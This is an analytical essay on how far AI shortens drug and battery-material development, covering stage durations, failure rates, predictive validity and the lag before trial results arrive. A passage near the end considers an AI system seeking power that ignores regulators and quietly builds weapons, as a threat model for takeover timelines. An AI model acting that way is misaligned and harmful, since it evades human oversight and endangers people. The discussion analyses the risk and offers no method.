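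The main weakness is delay. Structural biologists typically deposit a structure 11 months after collecting the data, and the archive makes it public about five months later. Curators then need time to link papers to proteins. As a result, when Hill and Stein downloaded their data in late 2025, they could only use papers up to 2024. They published their results in April 2026, almost five years after DeepMind released the first predictions.

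Their data therefore end before GPT-5 was choosing experiments at Ginkgo and the A-Lab. If studies of the AI systems released in 2026 take as long, the first good estimates of those systems' effect on a whole field will appear in about 2031, and estimates of their effect on approved drugs will take longer.

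## What the stage savings add up to over a whole project

Insilico reaches a preclinical candidate in about 13 months on average, 4.2 times as fast as the 4.5 years in Paul and colleagues' figures. But this stage is only a third of the 13.5 years from target to approval, so the whole project speeds up much less.

### Drugs

If the other nine years stay as they were, the project takes 10.1 years, a whole-project speedup of 1.34. If producing the candidate took no time, the project would take nine years, a speedup of 1.5. Insilico has therefore already saved about three quarters of the time that AI could save at this stage, leaving at most another 13 months to save.

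Other baselines mostly give smaller gains. Novartis's saving of 12 to 18 months on a three-year stage would make a project 1.09 to 1.14 times as fast if the later stages took nine years. Insilico's saving would make a project 1.27 times as fast if trials took as long as the longer ones for drugs approved in 2011–2020. But Paul and colleagues left out the search for a target. If that search normally takes three years and Insilico's 13 months include it, the project would be 1.64 times as fast.

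A tenfold speedup would take a drug from target to approval in 16.2 months. Insilico's 13 months to reach a candidate would leave 3.2 months for the later stages, which would have to be 34 times as fast as they are now. Even if reaching a candidate took no time, the later stages would have to be 6.7 times as fast.

| What changes | Years from target to approval | Whole-project speedup |
|---|---|---|
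| Candidate in 13 months | 10.1 | 1.34 |
| Instant candidate | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Candidate in 13 months, every later stage twice as fast | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Candidate in 13 months, trials and approval in one year | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Whatever a tenfold gain requires | 1.35 | 10 |

In the fourth row, trials take a year, as Amodei hopes they could, but the overall speedup is still well below tenfold because discovery and the animal safety studies together take two years.

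For some diseases, a single trial takes most of the 16.2 months. The main measure in rentosertib's Phase III trial is how fast patients' lung capacity declines over 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese summary of Insilico's filing. If Insilico took 13 months to find such a drug, tested it for 12 months and did everything else instantly, the project would be 6.5 times as fast as in Paul and colleagues' figures.

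### Materials

Materials projects have no standard stage durations, so the ones below are assumptions for a new solid electrolyte for a battery that nobody has a factory for. They total ten years, close to the eleven years between Goodenough's electrode and Sony's battery.

| Stage | Assumed years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a compound | 2 | Almost 0 |
| Making, measuring and improving it | 3 | 0.5 |
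| Testing how finished cells wear out | 2 | 2 |
| Scale-up | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5.5 |

The first saving is similar to what Microsoft and PNNL achieved with 80 hours of computing. The second assumes a self-driving laboratory with the median published acceleration factor of 6, and treats a sixfold cut in experiments as a sixfold cut in time, which is generous. Together they make the project 1.8 times as fast. Choosing the compound instantly would by itself make it only 1.25 times as fast, regardless of how many crystals the software searched.

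To speed up the project further, AI would have to shorten the last two stages. If software could predict wear well enough to cut the testing to three months, the speedup would rise to 2.7. If the electrolyte also suited existing factories, so that scale-up took one year, the speedup would reach 5.7. By contrast, a laboratory can use a better cell-free mixture, like those GPT-5 designed at Ginkgo, almost as soon as somebody finds it, so a faster search shortens nearly the whole project.

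Supporters of the compression claim disagree about how far the later stages can shrink. MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulations could replace many physical experiments in materials science, while Amodei lists materials science among the fields where experiments may take an irreducible amount of time. Results for computed crystals so far mostly support Amodei. Calculations have made it much easier to propose a compound, but researchers still cannot reliably predict what a synthesis will produce.

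### Fewer failures

These totals are for a project that succeeds at the first attempt, which is rare. Kimmitt and Vieira list the success rates in Paul and colleagues' model: 69% of candidates get through the safety studies, 54% of drugs pass Phase I, 34% pass Phase II, 70% pass Phase III and 91% of applications win approval. Together, these rates give each candidate an 8% chance of approval, so the industry needs about 12 candidates for each approved drug.

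Avoiding a late failure can save more time than faster discovery. Suppose a company's first drug for a disease fails at the end of Phase II, 9.5 years after the project began, and the company starts again and succeeds. Patients get a treatment after 23 years. If the company had found each candidate in 13 months, patients would have waited 16.2 years, a speedup of 1.4. If it had worked at the old pace but picked the right drug the first time, they would have waited 13.5 years, a speedup of 1.7. Companies often have a second compound under way before the first one fails, which shortens the delay a failure causes.

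Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, calculated how far improving speed, cost or success rates at each stage would help bring new drugs to market. Improving success rates in human trials had the largest effect. They conclude that choosing the right compounds to take forward is worth more than working faster or cutting costs, and that AI developers have paid far more attention to how to make a given compound than to which compound to make.

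*AI in drug discovery*, an OECD essay by Szalay of the drug discovery company Turbine.AI, draws on their work. Szalay estimates that cutting the failure rate at every step by a fifth, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. That is plausible if the cost of a project includes a share of the cost of failed projects. If every failure rate in Paul and colleagues' model were a fifth lower, companies would have to start about 11 projects for each approved drug instead of 24. Szalay makes an exception for the earliest stages, where running fewer experiments saves more than failing less often.

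Individual stages of drug discovery have sped up enormously before. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the labour needed to solve a protein structure with X-rays fell to at most a thousandth of what it had been. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

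They explain this by modeling research as a search through a large set of candidates. Each candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a true result in patients. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. For much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates.

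Suppose, in their model, that 1% of all compounds would work in patients, and a company takes forward only those that score in the top thousandth on a test with a correlation of 0.4. About 14% of the compounds it chooses will work. Testing ten times as many compounds and taking only the top ten-thousandth raises that share to 21%, while testing the original number and improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 23%.

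The difference grows when several tests follow one another. Scannell and Bosley calculate that with four steps, each accepting the top tenth of all candidates, a company must screen 22 candidates for each success if all the correlations are 0.9, and about 739 if they are 0.3. They explain the long decline by suggesting that the tests in use have become less predictive. Diseases with good tests soon get good drugs, so researchers move on to diseases with worse tests. This hypothesis is hard to check because companies rarely measure how well their tests predict results in patients.

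In the model, using AI to search more compounds helps a great deal if the test is good, but hardly at all if it is poor. A system that could predict what happens in patients would therefore make the existing gains in design and screening more valuable. There is little sign of such a system so far, since AI-discovered drugs fail in Phase II about as often as others.

Lack of suitable data is one likely reason. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, Bender (2021) describes a model trained on about 200 million measurements of whether compounds act on particular proteins. Data on benefit and harm in living bodies are scarcer and less clear. Whether a drug causes a side effect, for example, can depend on the dose, the patient's genes and sex, and the other medicines the patient takes. The task also gets harder as a project progresses. At the start, software only has to find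 some promising compounds among a million, but later it has to rule out every kind of serious harm from one compound.

### More projects at once and fewer steps

Running projects in parallel can also bring a treatment sooner, even if each project takes as long as before. If each candidate has an 8% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 57% with ten candidates and 92% with thirty. A company that could produce thirty candidates for one disease would probably need only one nine-year round of testing rather than several. These figures hold only if the candidates fail independently. Thirty drugs that act on the same wrong target would all fail, so the company would also need a variety of targets.

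It would also need patients. At the usual success rates, thirty candidates lead to about 21 Phase I trials, 11 Phase II trials and four Phase III trials. AI lowers the cost of finding candidates but not of running trials. Earlier approval might attract some of the money, because companies would have longer to sell each drug before its patent ran out. Teslo cites an estimate from cancer research that each year saved in getting a treatment to market raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

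In Amodei's forecast, work runs in parallel, each round of drug development takes about a year, and a drug needs only "a few tries". Three such rounds would fit into his 5 to 10 years. At the current eight years from Phase I to approval, three successive rounds would take 24 years, and parallel work would not reduce that to ten. The forecast for medicine therefore depends on faster trials or on getting most drugs right the first time.

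Skipping even a small step in the trials helps considerably, because AI has hardly shortened that part of the project. Sanofi estimated that skipping a dose-selection study saved at least a year. For a project that finds its candidate in 13 months, cutting a year from the trials would raise the overall speedup from 1.34 to 1.49, almost as much as finding the candidate instantly would.

Amodei expects more capable AI to remove much larger steps. It might invent laboratory methods for learning what researchers now learn from live animals, help improve the clinical trial system, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He accepts that other factors would at first limit what AI could do, but thinks it would increasingly find ways around them.

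### Would far more capable AI meet the same limits?

Sceptics can argue that the slow stages have little to do with how clever the researchers are. Teslo compares clinical trials to housing in London, where people have known how to build homes for centuries but planning rules and local opposition stop them from doing so. Biology also causes delays, and ageing is an extreme case. To show that a drug makes people live longer, researchers would have to follow many people for decades, unless they first agreed on something quicker to measure.

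Bender quotes a similar prediction from a 2001 article, written when the human genome had just become available, that the number of drug targets would rise from 483 to between 3,000 and 10,000. A 2017 estimate put the number at 667. Sequencing had become vastly faster, but researchers couldn't tell from a list of genes which proteins drugs should act on.

Amodei replies that people wrongly picture AI as a tool for analysing data. He means a "virtual biologist" that would also run experiments and invent new ways to measure things. None of the systems behind the drugs, crystals and laboratories of the early 2020s came close to that. PandaOmics ranked genes and Chemistry42 proposed molecules, while people decided what to test, hired the contractors and planned the trials. The speedup formula treats those other stages as fixed because narrow tools didn't change them, but that isn't evidence that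 a more general system wouldn't.

Rentosertib's timeline helps to separate the time animals and patients take to respond from the time organisations take. The main mouse experiment took 21 days, the preliminary safety study 14 days and treatment in Phase IIa 12 weeks, while treatment in Phase III takes 52 weeks for each patient. These add up to about 16 months, or about 13% of the roughly 122 months expected from the search for a target to the main Phase III results. The true share is higher, because the 16 months leave out Phase I and the formal animal safety studies, but even doubling the figure would bring it to only about a quarter.

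Most of the ten years has been or will be spent making compounds, recruiting patients, analysing results, writing plans and getting permission. Better organisation could shorten much of this. The best evidence is Pfizer's nirmatrelvir, which went from project start to emergency authorisation in 21 months, 7.7 times as fast as in Paul and colleagues' figures. Pfizer had a head start from the SARS outbreak, and the trials could be short because COVID-19 runs its course in weeks. But the drug still needed a chemistry programme, animal studies and human trials.

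This weakens the claim that experiments on living things make large speedups impossible, but it doesn't show that more intelligence would produce them. Governments and companies moved quickly in 2020 because of an emergency. They have known how to do so since then, yet trials across the industry have not become shorter. A superhuman system could plan recruitment and draft every document in an afternoon, but a hospital would still have to agree to take part and a regulator would still have to accept the plan.

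Whether such a system would need fewer experiments is harder to judge. Better predictions have already cut the number of rounds in molecule design, as at Novo Nordisk. The same might happen with trials if the information needed to predict a drug's effect in people already exists, scattered across papers, patient records and old trial data that nobody has been able to combine. If it doesn't exist yet, somebody will have to collect it from people, however intelligent the system is. Amodei accepts this point in general. He writes that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

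AI has not yet improved Phase II results, which suggests that missing information limits progress in biology. But few trials are complete, and the models behind them are several years old. A much better system might extract more from the same data, as AlphaFold did when it predicted protein structures from sequences and known structures that had been public for years.

### Technologies that need no approval

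Medicines are an unusually slow case. Human trials and approval take up eight of Paul and colleagues' 13.5 years, and regulators also require much of the work done in the year before that. A developer who needed only a compound that worked in the laboratory could stop at the candidate stage, after 4.5 years by the old methods or 13 months at Insilico's pace. The whole project would then be 4.2 times as fast, because it would consist only of the stage that AI speeds up.

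Amodei includes laws and the need to avoid harming people among the limits on what AI can do quickly, and he assumes that an AI system with good values would respect those limits. A system trying to seize power would have no such reason to wait for a regulator, so the slow progress of rentosertib does not show that new weapons must also take a decade.

But having no regulator removes only some of the delays. The battery in the example above faces no equivalent of a clinical trial, yet endurance tests and scale-up still take half of its ten years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a huge budget and no approval process, but it needed years to build the plants that made its uranium and plutonium. A secret project might take even longer at this stage, because it would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. Someone planning a takeover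 would also have reason to test a weapon thoroughly, since it would have to work the first time.

The speed of such a project depends on the technology. If the result is software, or something that existing machines can make in small quantities, design may be almost the only step that takes much time. If the result needs new factories, the battery is a better guide to its timeline than the drug candidate. The measurements from the 2020s cover neither kind of military technology, so they neither confirm nor refute the short timelines in takeover arguments.

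### The lag between tools and results

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose of rentosertib on 9 September 2026, almost six years after choosing the molecule. It made that choice seven months before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's first batch of predicted structures and almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the main results arrive in late 2029, the software being tested will be nine or ten years old.

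The same delay applies to today's tools. The table shows the timeline for a project that starts in December 2026, reaches a candidate at Insilico's average pace and then takes as long as Paul and colleagues assumed for the remaining stages.

| Result | Date |
|---|---|
| Candidate chosen | January 2028 |
| First human dose | January 2029 |
| Phase II results | January 2033 |
| Phase III results | July 2035 |
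| Approval | January 2037 |

AI is changing much faster than this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled professional needs, and the professionals METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows twelvefold in the 13 months that Insilico needs to find one candidate.

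METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a system that can write programs for days without help may not be better at predicting what a drug does to a lung. Still, the gap is so large that human trial results can't keep up with new AI systems. A researcher in 2026 who asks whether AI chooses good targets has to rely on targets that much weaker systems chose.

The lag most affects success rates, compound counts and acceleration factors, which depend on the quality of the software and so go out of date as it improves. The language model that chose catalysts in Liverpool and the one that matched colours with a dye-mixing robot already gave very different impressions of how well such models choose experiments. Figures for how long the slow steps take go out of date much less. A trial that measures decline over 52 weeks takes that long whether the pill was designed with software from 2019 or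 2026, and it will get shorter only if someone finds a faster measure that regulators accept.

Some evidence about newer systems will arrive sooner. Researchers can use self-driving laboratories to compare a new model with an old one in weeks, and companies will know by 2028 whether projects that began in 2026 reached a candidate much faster than 13 months. If trials also begin to finish early, the gaps between phases will shorten before any of the drugs is approved.
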